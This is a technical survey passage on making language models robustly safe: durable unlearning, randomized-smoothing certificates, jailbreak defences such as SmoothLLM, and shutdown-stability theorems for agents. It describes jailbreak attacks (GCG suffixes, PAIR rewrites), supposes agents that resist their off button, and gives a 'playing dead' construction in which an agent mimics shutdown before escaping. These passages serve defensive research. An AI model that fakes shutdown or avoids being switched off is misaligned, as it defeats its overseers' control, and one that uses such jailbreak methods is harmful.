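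The final combination kept nearly all of the model's general ability, and further training restored little of the unlearned knowledge. If 25% accuracy is taken as the level of guessing, the model ended with 20% of its original knowledge, compared with 91% for RMU. MCU had little effect on its own. With MLP breaking, most of the gain came from the older CIR technique, and adding MCU lowered the final accuracy by another 5.6 points. The paper also reports that MCU cut the rise in accuracy during further training from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but this comparison exaggerates MCU's contribution because the version without it started below the level of guessing.

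### Distilling into fresh weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce another model's output probabilities. Lee and colleagues used it to show that two models can behave alike and still retain different knowledge. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an ideal model on the English alone. They then trained two students to match the ideal model's outputs on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

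Both students matched the ideal model almost perfectly. When the researchers trained them on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual model learned it quickly, while the other was about as slow as the ideal model. The same happened with arithmetic. Unlearning can therefore leave the old ability in the weights even when the outputs are almost exactly right.

An ideal model is not available in practice, so Lee and colleagues next used models that had gone through ordinary unlearning as teachers. Students that started from random weights again relearned much more slowly than their teachers. To reduce the cost, the researchers also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

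$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is the random noise normally used to initialize a network. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, each weight keeps 40% of its value and receives noise at 6% of the usual scale. More damage made the unlearning more durable but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the result was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation.

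The method was less convincing on Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model. In tests with WMDP, it slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled for too short a time, using only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Knowledge that a model never learned does not need to be suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing text related to dangerous biology from the training data. One filter removed every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of pretraining documents. A more selective version passed some flagged documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did as well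 as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise their scores on these topics. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, which scored highest in the comparison by Che and colleagues.

The contrast between 10,000 steps and 16 steps suggests that the unlearned Llama models had kept most of their knowledge, but the two experiments are not directly comparable because they used different models and training settings. Even the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored only about 50% on the biology questions, so it had less knowledge to lose than Llama-3.

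Filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt. They answered questions well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them the relevant passage. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so a developer who finds unwanted knowledge in a finished model has to choose between retraining, distillation and unlearning.

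## Guarantees obtained by averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing produces certificates by averaging a score over random noise. The average changes slowly even if the score jumps, so the certificates also cover perturbations that nobody has tested.

### Why the average changes slowly

Let $S(z)$ be any score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for a harmful answer, where $z$ can vary continuously. The smoothed score is

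$$\bar S(z)=\mathbb E_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[S(z+\epsilon)\big].$$

If $S$ is always 0 or 1, the smoothed score $\bar S(z)$ is the share of noisy points around $z$ that are safe. Shifting $z$ slightly barely changes the distribution of these points, so the safe share can hardly change. The slope of $\bar S$ never exceeds $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)\approx0.4/\sigma$, whatever the shape of $S$.

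Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived a sharper bound by looking for the worst possible case. Suppose the smoothed score at $z$ is $p$ and the cloud then shifts by $\delta$. Points ahead of the shift become more likely and points behind it less likely. The score that suffers most is therefore 1 everywhere behind a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ and 0 everywhere beyond it. For the average to equal $p$, the boundary must lie at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ ahead of $z$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The shift uses up $\|\delta\|$ of that distance, so for any score

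$$\bar S(z+\delta)\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

The bound stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. For $p=0.9$ and $\sigma=1$, this radius is 1.28.

$p$ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because a model with the flat boundary would fail just beyond this one. In the linear example from the opening section, a refusal with a margin of 3 survived noise of standard deviation 1 with probability $\Phi(3)=0.9987$. The formula converts that probability to a radius of 3, exactly the length of the shortest shift that removes the refusal.

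In practice, one estimates $p$ by sampling, and the radius grows slowly with the number of samples. If 100 noisy copies are all safe, one can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of $1.5\sigma$. If 100,000 copies are all safe, the radius is still only $3.8\sigma$. More noise gives a larger radius but a less accurate model. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier that was right 67% of the time. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, using a smoothed classifier that was right 44% of the time.

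### Voting over altered prompts

Gaussian noise cannot be added to characters, so defences for prompts use random edits instead. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of a prompt, changes a random few percent of the characters in each, and has the model answer every copy. A judge labels each answer safe or harmful, and the user receives an answer with the majority label.

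If each of 10 copies gets a safe answer with independent probability 0.8, the chance that at least six are safe is

$$\sum_{t=6}^{10}\binom{10}{t}\,0.8^t\,0.2^{10-t}\approx 0.967.$$

SmoothLLM also counts a five-five tie as safe, which raises the figure to 0.994. Voting helps only if a single copy is usually safe. If each copy is safe with probability 0.4, the vote is safe 37% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy.

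The defence relies on the fact that a few random character changes usually break the suffix produced by GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an automated attack that appends a string of odd characters to a harmful request. Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is $k$-unstable, meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least $k$ of the suffix's characters have changed. The chance of a safe vote can then be calculated with combinatorics. Their average attack prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Altering 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If $k=8$, a single altered copy is safe about 78% of the time, and a vote of 10 copies is safe about 99% of the time.

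This result is much weaker than a certificate in the sense used so far, which would cover every prompt within some distance of a harmful request. It covers only an attack that someone has already found, and only if that attack is fragile in the assumed way. A harmful request in persuasive ordinary language may not be fragile, because a model can understand it despite a few typing errors.

SmoothLLM cut the success rate of GCG from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% when it used more than six copies of each prompt and randomly replaced characters in each copy. Against PAIR, an attack that uses a language model to rewrite requests in ordinary language, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. An attack optimized against an approximation of SmoothLLM did no better than the original GCG, though a better approximation might produce a stronger attack.

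SmoothLLM also makes the model less useful. With 5% of characters altered and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. To avoid this, Robey and colleagues propose answering the original prompt whenever the vote comes out safe. As printed, that rule would return the harmful answer whenever the vote had worked against an attack, because the original prompt is the one that defeats the model. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random characters with rewrites that keep the prompt's meaning. It reports a better balance between safety and usefulness than earlier defences.

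### A probabilistic version

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the $k$-unstable assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it does not hold. The ASR declined gradually as more characters changed and never quite reached zero. For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

$$\text{ASR}(k)\approx0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013.$$

They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ characters of its suffix have changed. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, the curve gives $k=6$. In their example, a prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and the defence alters 24 of the 240 at random. At least six of the altered characters fall in the suffix 98% of the time, so each copy is safe with a probability of at least $0.95\times0.98\approx0.93$. They recommend 10 copies to reach a 95% chance of a safe vote.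 By their formula, two copies would give 99.5%, because a tie counts as safe.

But $\varepsilon$ is an average over many attacks, while the formula requires it to hold for each one. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive any such change and the other 95% never do. The average is 5%, but a surviving suffix succeeds on every copy. Voting then gives a safe answer for 95% of attacks, however many copies the defence uses. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker cannot see the random changes or adapt to them. They note that the defence would need a larger $k$ against PAIR, so the guarantee applies to a new attack only after new measurements.

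### Hiding tokens at random

A certificate for prompts should depend only on how much of the prompt an attacker changes. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* shows how to calculate one for any kind of random edit, using the same reasoning that produced the flat boundary for Gaussian noise. Each noisy prompt has one probability of arising from the original prompt and another of arising from the altered one. The worst possible model is safe on the noisy prompts whose probability drops most, up to a total original probability of $p$. Finding these prompts is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the best set of items that fits within a limited capacity. A simple greedy method solves it when scores can take any value between 0 and 1. When scores can only be 0 or 1, a slower method gives a tighter bound.

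Hiding tokens makes the calculation easy. Suppose a prompt has $N$ tokens, an attacker replaces $r$ of them, and the defence shows the model a random selection of $n$ tokens. The selection misses every replaced token with probability

$$\rho=\binom{N-r}{n}\bigg/\binom{N}{n},$$

and in that case the model sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. The attack can therefore affect at most a share $1-\rho$ of the copies. If a share $p$ was safe before, at least $p-(1-\rho)$ is safe afterwards, and the majority is certain to hold if

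$$p>\tfrac32-\rho.$$

Since $p$ cannot exceed 1, this requires $\rho$ to be greater than one half.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, built a defence of this kind for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A model may no longer recognize a harmful request when a third of its prompt is missing. Their noise-augmented alignment therefore trains the model to respond correctly to safety-related prompts with a random share of the tokens hidden. The defence always keeps the fixed parts of the chat format. They assume that an attacker may know the model completely and use any method, but can replace only a limited number of the user's tokens. The theorem does not directly cover an added suffix, because it makes the prompt longer.

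With 70% of the tokens visible, the attack success rate of GCG fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. Cheng and colleagues also report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens, and that 73.5% of harmful prompts are guaranteed a correct result after any five replacements. These certified results do not follow from their proof, because the proof derives the condition above, while the theorem and the algorithm use a weaker one, $2p-1>1-2\rho$.

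The weaker condition is wrong because it can certify a refusal that an attack overturns. Suppose a model refuses unless it sees one trigger word, and an attacker replaces another word with that trigger. With 70% of tokens visible, the trigger appears in 70% of the copies, so the model complies on most of them. Before the attack, $p=1$, and with $\rho=0.3$ the weaker condition becomes $1>0.4$, which would certify the refusal.

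The next table compares the median radii in the paper with the largest radius that the valid condition could ever allow.

| Tokens visible | Chance of hiding one replaced token | Largest valid radius | Reported median radius | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.3 | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 6 | 28 | 34.2% |

At the recommended 70% visibility, the method cannot certify robustness to even one replaced token. It can certify several replacements only when it hides so many tokens that the model does little better than guessing on general knowledge. Even the weaker condition would not support an average radius of 14.6, because the 100,000 samples the researchers used allow a radius of at most seven at 70% visibility, even if every sample is safe.

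The measured fall in ASR does not depend on the theorem and may well be real. The effect on accuracy is less certain, because the paper reports MMLU accuracy at the same setting as both 94.1% and 67.9%. Very large radii would be undesirable anyway, since 15 replacements can turn a 15-token request into any other of the same length, including harmless ones.

Sound certificates for text exist only for simpler tasks. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) smooths text classifiers by deleting random tokens. Because deletion changes the length of the text, the certificates cover insertions and deletions as well as replacements, and they assume nothing about the attack beyond the number of edits. The method raises the deletion rate for longer texts, which can lose more of their words and remain recognizable. This increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to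 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is only about five more edits, because each further edit multiplies the number of possible texts by millions. The method could suit a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless, but it does not certify the answers a chatbot writes.

### Guarantees against accidental changes

Many changes to prompts are accidents, such as typing errors or a different layout, and a guarantee against accidents can be less strict than one against an attacker. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) assume there is no attacker and certify that a model's answer stays correct under at least 90% of random changes of a given kind. This applies the probabilistic requirement from the opening section to prompts.

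Their certificate starts from the model's margin, which is how far the correct answer's score exceeds those of its rivals. Suppose the margin is 3, and random changes lower it by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The answer fails only if the margin falls by another 2, which would put it four standard deviations below its new average. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the chance of this is at most $1/4^2\approx6\%$, so the answer qualifies for the certificate.

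The average drop matters as much as the spread. Zhou and colleagues call this drop perturbation-induced bias and subtract an estimate of it from the model's scores. In the example, a perfect correction would put failure six standard deviations from the mean and lower the limit on its probability to 3%. Unlike smoothing, the correction needs only one run of the model per prompt.

They tested three base models with 7 to 8 billion weights on classification tasks where the first token gives the answer. The table shows the average share of examples they could certify with Chebyshev's inequality, before and after the correction.

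| Model | Changes of layout | Changes of text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% → 17.4% | 20.7% → 29.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.9% → 36.4% | 8.8% → 13.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.4% → 55.7% | 32.4% → 63.8% |

The correction usually lowered accuracy on unchanged prompts, by 1% to 16% on average depending on the model and the type of change. Accuracy on certified examples stayed almost perfect when the researchers altered them, so the guarantees held. The guarantees are also conservative, because Chebyshev's inequality requires a distance of 3.2 standard deviations to guarantee a failure rate of at most 10%, while 1.3 would be enough if the margins followed a normal distribution. None of the tasks involved refusals, but the method could naturally be applied to the first-token margin between refusing and complying.

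### A certificate for the weights

Chen and colleagues applied Gaussian smoothing to the weights of language models. Take $z$ to be the weights $\theta$ and $S(\theta)$ the share of safe answers on a benchmark. If fine-tuning changes the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, the general bound becomes

$$\bar S(\theta_1)\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar S(\theta_0)\big)-\frac{\|\theta_1-\theta_0\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

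The guarantee depends only on the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. It makes no assumption about the training data or purpose, so it covers harmful as well as harmless fine-tuning.

For Qwen2.5-7B, they established by sampling that the smoothed safety score on AdvBench is at least 0.9 at $\sigma=0.003$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$, the bound stays above one half for weight changes shorter than

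$$0.003\times1.28\approx0.0038.$$

With a smoothed score of 0.94, the limit would be about 0.0047. The table shows how quickly the guarantee disappears. The simpler bound uses only the maximum slope, $0.4/\sigma=133$.

| Length of the weight change | Guaranteed safety score | Simpler bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 0.002 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 0.0038 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
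| 0.01 | 0.02 | none |

Those lengths are tiny for a model of this size. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion weights, and the square root of that number is about 87,000. Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.003$ therefore has a length of about $0.003\times87{,}000\approx260$. One step of the Adam optimizer can move every weight by about the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a full-parameter step can have a length of

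$$0.00001\times87{,}000\approx0.87,$$

which is more than 200 times the certified radius. Even a change of number format can be too large. Weights near 0.01 lie 0.00006 apart in the 16-bit format bfloat16, so rounding a more precise copy of such a model would move it by about 1.5.

The certificate thus covers less than one ordinary training step, so it provides no assurance about fine-tuning in practice. Qwen may still remain safe after more training, because the bound assumes the worst score consistent with a smoothed value of 0.9, and the model's actual score may be far better.

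The certified radius is much shorter than the noise vector because the noise has a typical size of only 0.003 along the direction of any one fine-tuning step, so it tests the model only about that far in that direction.

A wider basin would increase the radius, but not nearly enough to cover one step of length 0.87. If the smoothed score were 0.9 at $\sigma=0.01$, the radius would be 0.013. With the same score, $\sigma$ would have to be about 0.68 to cover the step, many times the size of a typical weight. Raising the score instead would not work either. At $\sigma=0.003$, it would have to differ from 1 by less than one part in $10^{18{,}000}$, which is too small a difference to establish by sampling.

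The threshold of one half, which makes sense for a majority vote on one prompt, is also lenient here. $S$ is an average over a benchmark, and a model that answers almost half of all harmful requests is not safe. Guaranteeing a score of 0.8 would require a weight change shorter than about 0.0013.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split the training data among many separately trained models and take a majority vote. This avoids measuring distances between weights. The vote can change only if an attacker alters enough training examples.

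### From one noisy model to a guarantee

The weight certificate applies to the average over many noisy copies, and Chen and colleagues point out that a developer would normally use just one. For that case they give another theorem. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, a single noisy copy satisfies

$$S(\theta+\epsilon)\ \ge\ \bar S(\theta)-L\,\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)},$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the original, unsmoothed score. Nobody has bounded $L$ for a language model, and for this score no finite bound can exist. The judge marks each answer 0 or 1, so on a benchmark of 520 prompts the score drops by 1/520 at the instant one refusal fails, however small the weight change that caused it.

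A smoother score would need a very small constant $L$. With $\sigma=0.003$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the last term is $0.0091\,L$, so a loss of at most 0.1 requires $L$ to be below 11. Even for the smoothed score, the proven constant is 133, which would give a correction of 1.2, larger than the entire 0-to-1 scale.

A weaker guarantee does not require a Lipschitz constant. If the average score is 0.9, the average shortfall from a perfect score of 1 is 0.1, so by Markov's inequality at most 20% of noisy copies can have a shortfall of 0.5 or more. A single random copy therefore scores above 0.5 with probability at least 80%. Experiments by Chen and colleagues provide reassuring evidence, though not proof, that one copy gives results comparable to those of several.

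### Replacing tokens instead of weights

Chen and colleagues also carry the weight certificate over to prompts. Replacing "hi" with another token in the prompt gives the next layer the same vector as keeping "hi" and overwriting its vector in the embedding layer with the other token's. A replacement in the prompt is thus equivalent to a change in the weights. If the prompt swaps tokens with vectors $u_1,\dots,u_k$ for tokens with vectors $u'_1,\dots,u'_k$, the equivalent weight change has length

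$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|u_i-u'_i\|^2},$$

and the earlier bound then limits the loss of safety.

The equivalence fails if one of the tokens also appears elsewhere in the conversation, because overwriting its vector changes every occurrence. The paper describes the result as a heuristic analysis, not a full certificate for text. The analysis also excludes attacks that change how the text is split into tokens, such as random capitalization.

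The certificate covers very few token replacements at a radius of 0.0038. If two vectors of 4,096 numbers differ by only 0.001 in each coordinate, the distance between them is 0.064, about 17 times the radius. Chen and colleagues say that the model is robust to swaps between near-identical tokens, such as the same word with and without a leading space, but that only a small fraction of all possible swaps have such negligible effects. This is partly desirable, since a model has to respond differently to different words. But it means the certificate provides little information about robustness to jailbreaks, which usually change much more than a space.

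### Training with Gaussian noise

If tolerance of noise determines the certificate, a developer can train for it directly. The Gaussian-augmented optimizer of Chen and colleagues draws new noise at each step, computes the gradient at the noisy weights, and applies it to the original ones. This minimizes the average loss

$$\mathbb E_{\epsilon}\big[\mathcal L(\theta+\epsilon)\big]\approx\mathcal L(\theta)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\sum_i\lambda_i,$$

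where the $\lambda_i$ are the curvatures of the loss in all directions. Unlike ShaPO and sharpness-aware unlearning, this method needs no search for the most damaging direction, but the sum hardly reflects the few sharp directions that harmful fine-tuning may follow.

The experiment in which this training widened the basin and reduced forgetting used a small GPT-2 model and a $\sigma$ of 0.01. The model learned more slowly at first than with the ordinary optimizer, but gradually closed most of the gap. Its small size also helps the certificate. With 127 million weights, an Adam step at a learning rate of 0.00001 has a length of about 0.11, so a smoothed score of 0.9 would give a certified radius of about a ninth of one step. For a given learning rate, step length grows with the square root of the number of weights, so in a larger model $\sigma$ would have to grow by the same factor as the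 step length to keep this ratio.

Chen and colleagues also propose a second argument for the method, independent of the certificate, that benign fine-tuning does no more damage than random noise because fine-tuning is meant to improve the model, while noise changes it at random. Across the optimizers they compared, the models damaged least by noise were also damaged least by fine-tuning. But this pattern comes from a few small models, and nobody has proved that the limit holds. Their measurements on Qwen2.5-7B also count against it as a general rule, since the basin was narrower along the direction of fine-tuning on Alpaca than along random directions of the same length.

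## Proofs that an agent which accepts shutdown keeps doing so

Randomized smoothing certifies a score for one answer at a time. An AI agent takes many steps, and each step affects what it encounters next, so the effects of a small change can build up. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) asked when an agent that is safe in one environment stays safe in a similar one. They call an agent safe if it ends up shut down. They chose this criterion because a power-seeking agent would almost always avoid shutdown, and because people can limit the damage from an agent that accepts it.

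### Environments and safe states

Gunter and colleagues model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward received $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one received immediately. The agent is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Some states, such as "switched off", are safe states. These are absorbing, meaning the agent can never leave them.

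The first result is about near-optimal policies, which are a simple model of very capable agents that pursue a known goal. A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if, from every state, its expected discounted reward is less than $\varepsilon$ below the best possible. An MDP is $(N,\varepsilon)$-safe if every $\varepsilon$-optimal policy reaches a safe state within $N$ steps on average, wherever it starts.

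Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 when it finishes its task and shuts down, and nothing otherwise, with $\gamma=0.9$. If it does so with probability $p$ at each step, its expected reward is $p/(0.1+0.9p)$. The best policy has $p=1$ and earns 1. Any policy whose expected reward is within 0.1 of that must have $p$ above 0.47 and so takes at most 2.1 steps on average, which makes the MDP $(3,\,0.1)$-safe. Policies within 0.9 of the best can take up to 91 steps on average.

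Few goals meet this condition. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many models represent shutdown as a single state that leads only to itself, so an agent chooses it only under a very particular reward function. If an agent that stays on can reach nine other states and remain in any of them, and all ten rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, a patient agent prefers shutdown only one time in ten. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a related theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under his conditions, an agent will reliably prevent its off button from being pressed if it can influence the button and prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it.

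Gunter and colleagues therefore start from an agent that is already safe, for whatever reason. Making every reward negative except the zero reward after shutdown can produce such an agent, but it switches itself off at the first chance and does no useful work. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) tries to use the goal of shutting down as a safeguard, so that an AI that becomes able to break out of an inner sandbox would press its off button before it could escape an outer one. The draft theorem has to assume that capabilities do not jump suddenly and that the AI pursues the intended goal.

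### Measuring the distance between environments

Two environments can differ in their number of states and still behave alike, so Gunter and colleagues compare behaviour. They use the bisimulation metric, which other researchers had developed. With the weights that Gunter and colleagues choose for their counterexample, the distance between two states is

$$d(s,s')=\max_a\big\{(1-\gamma)\,|R(s,a)-R'(s',a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(s,a),P'(s',a)\big)\big\}.$$

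$R$ is the immediate reward and $P$ the distribution over next states. Turning one distribution into the other means moving probability between states, and $W_d$ is the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance $d$. The definition is circular, because $W_d$ depends on the distances between the next states, but exactly one set of distances satisfies the equation.

Let $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose two states have rewards that differ by 0.2. If both lead to the same next state, the distance between them is $d=0.1\times0.2=0.02$. If each state always leads back to itself, then $d=0.02+0.9\,d$, so $d=0.2$, which is ten times as large because the reward difference recurs at every step.

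The distance between two environments is the largest distance from any state in either one to its nearest counterpart in the other. Splitting a state into two that behave identically produces an environment at distance zero from the original.

### The theorem for near-optimal agents

Theorem 5.7 of the paper covers an environment $M$ that is $(N,\varepsilon)$-safe. It states that there is a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, which depends on $M$, such that a second environment $M'$ is $(N+1,\,\varepsilon/2)$-safe if it meets two conditions:

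- $M'$ is less than $\delta$ away from $M$.
- The safe states of $M'$ are isolated, meaning that every other state is more than $\sqrt\delta$ away from them.

In the task example, every policy within 0.05 of the best in a sufficiently similar environment would shut down within four steps on average. The extra step and the halved tolerance are arbitrary, since a small enough $\delta$ makes both the added time and the reduction in tolerance as small as one likes.

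The proof uses a bound on distance to bound a probability. If two matching states are less than $\delta$ apart, and any probability that goes to a non-matching state must move a distance of at least $\sqrt\delta$, then at most about $\delta/\sqrt\delta=\sqrt\delta$ of the probability can go to non-matching states. A small enough change in the transition probabilities changes the average time to shutdown by less than one step.

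The theorem gives no formula for $\delta$, but we can estimate from the proof how small it may have to be. An agent that shuts down with probability 0.1 at each step takes 10 steps on average. To keep the average below 11, the probability must stay above $1/11\approx0.0909$, so $\sqrt\delta$ can be at most about 0.009 and $\delta$ about 0.00008. For an agent that takes 1,000 steps on average, the same calculation gives a $\delta$ of about $10^{-12}$. The agent may tolerate a larger $\delta$, but this argument would not prove it. Checking whether two environments are that close also takes a lot of computation, because the worst-case computing time grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of states.

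### Playing dead

The theorem is false without isolation, as Gunter and colleagues show with an agent that plays dead. They start with a safe environment with one zero-reward shutdown state and add a lookalike of that state. Every transition that used to lead to shutdown now leads to the lookalike. There, one action gives a tiny reward and a tiny chance of escape to a state where the agent can earn more. All other actions leave the agent where it is.

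Suppose the reward and the chance of escape are both 0.001, and $\gamma=0.9$. The lookalike is then within

$$\frac{0.001}{0.1+0.9\times0.001}\approx0.01$$

of real shutdown, and smaller values bring it as close as one likes. An agent that keeps trying to escape will seem to be switched off for about 1,000 steps before it returns to work. The new environment is about as close to the old one as the lookalike is to shutdown, yet the agent never shuts down. The theorem does not apply, because for environments 0.01 apart it would require every other state to be more than 0.1 away from shutdown.

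This construction proves that similar environments can differ completely in whether shutdown happens. It doesn't show that the agent chose to deceive anyone, because no available action leads to real shutdown. But if both real shutdown and the lookalike were available, an optimal agent would still take the lookalike. With an escape destination worth 1, the lookalike is worth about 0.019 and shutdown is worth zero. Gunter and colleagues note that the behavior resembles that of digital organisms that played dead in computer evolution experiments.

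Isolation is hard to check in practice because the metric discounts the future. The agent's possible actions a thousand steps from now barely affect the distance, but they matter a great deal to people who believe the agent is off.

### The theorem for a fixed policy

The second result does not require a reward function. It concerns one known policy, such as a language model, whose behaviour changes smoothly with its input. A state consists of the activations at some layer of the model and facts about the world that the model has no access to. The actions are tokens, and the policy is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. The environment determines the model's next input.

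Safety is now the probability $P_{\text{safe}}$ that the agent ever reaches a safe state when its starting state is drawn from a given distribution. This definition suits language models, which give almost every token some probability and so can never be guaranteed to shut down. Developers can estimate $P_{\text{safe}}$ by running the model many times in a sandbox.

The environment can change in two ways. The activations $s_i$ can shift because the model reads slightly different text, and the transition probabilities can change. Gunter and colleagues combine the two into one size:

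$$\|\delta M\|=\tfrac12\,|S|\,b\sum_i\|\delta s_i\|+\sum_{i,a,j}|\delta P(s_i,a,s_j)|.$$

$|S|$ is the number of states. The constant $b$ serves as a Lipschitz constant because it limits the total change in the token probabilities per unit of change in the activations.

By Theorem 6.5, if the change is small enough, $P_{\text{safe}}$ falls by less than

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)|S_{\text{safe}}|\;\|\delta M\|.$$

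Here $|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of safe states, and $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities among the unfinished states, which are those from which the agent can still reach shutdown. A larger $\lambda$ means the agent finishes more slowly.

The guarantee limits only how far a small change can lower $P_{\text{safe}}$, which can still jump upwards. If an agent would otherwise stay in some state forever, adding a one-in-a-million chance per step of moving from there to shutdown raises $P_{\text{safe}}$ from 0 to 1.

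### An agent that shuts down one time in ten

Consider an agent with one working state and one available action. At each step it shuts down with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays where it is. There is one safe state. There is also a trap state that the agent could never leave, but at present nothing leads there. Then $\lambda=0.9$, and the theorem's factor is

$$10\times(1+10)\times1=110.$$

Suppose we move a small probability $\eta$ from shutdown to the trap. The agent then ends in the safe state with probability $(0.1-\eta)/0.1=1-10\eta$, so safety falls by $10\eta$. One transition probability fell by $\eta$ and another rose by $\eta$, so the size of the change is $2\eta$, and the actual loss of safety is 5 times that. For $\eta=0.001$, safety falls by 1%, while the theorem allows for a fall of 22%.

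A direct argument gives the exact rate. Each time the agent visits a state, a change to that state's transition probabilities can cost at most half the size of the change. The average number of visits to any one state is at most $1/(1-\lambda)$. For small changes, the loss is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{2(1-\lambda)}\,\|\delta M\|,$$

which is 5 times the change in this example. This also repairs a weak step in the published proof, which treats $\lambda$ as a limit on how far the transition matrix can stretch a vector. That isn't true of every transition matrix, but the theorem's bound still holds, because it is always larger than this one.

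Agents that shut down slowly are fragile even by the sharper bound. If the agent shuts down with probability 0.001 per step, the theorem's factor is about a million and the sharper bound's factor is 500. Diverting all of that probability to the trap is a change of size 0.002, and it reduces safety from 1 to 0.

### Shifts in the activations

The theorem's measure of size is especially wasteful for changes in what the model reads. If there are 1,000 states, $b=1$, and every activation moves by 0.001, the first term of $\|\delta M\|$ is

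$$\tfrac12\times1{,}000\times1{,}000\times0.001=500.$$

A bound on a probability is useless at that size, and a language model has far more than 1,000 possible states.

Comparing runs of the original and changed agents side by side works better. If no activation moves by more than $r$ and the transition probabilities stay the same, the probability that the two runs choose different tokens at any given step can be kept to at most $\tfrac12br$. If the original agent takes $T$ steps on average before it shuts down or gets trapped, the probability that the runs diverge before then is at most $\tfrac12brT$, and so is the loss of safety. With $b=1$, $r=0.001$ and $T=10$, this bound is 0.5%, regardless of the number of states. It also applies to changes that aren't infinitesimal, as long as $b$ holds everywhere between the old and new activations.

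To apply the theorem, one must still find $b$, a limit on the policy's gradient that holds throughout a neighbourhood, not just at one input. Gunter and colleagues write that the policy's largest gradient can be computed efficiently from the network's specification. But according to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), computing an exact local Lipschitz constant is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the network's layers is an easy way to get an upper bound, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) warns that this bound is usually far too high.

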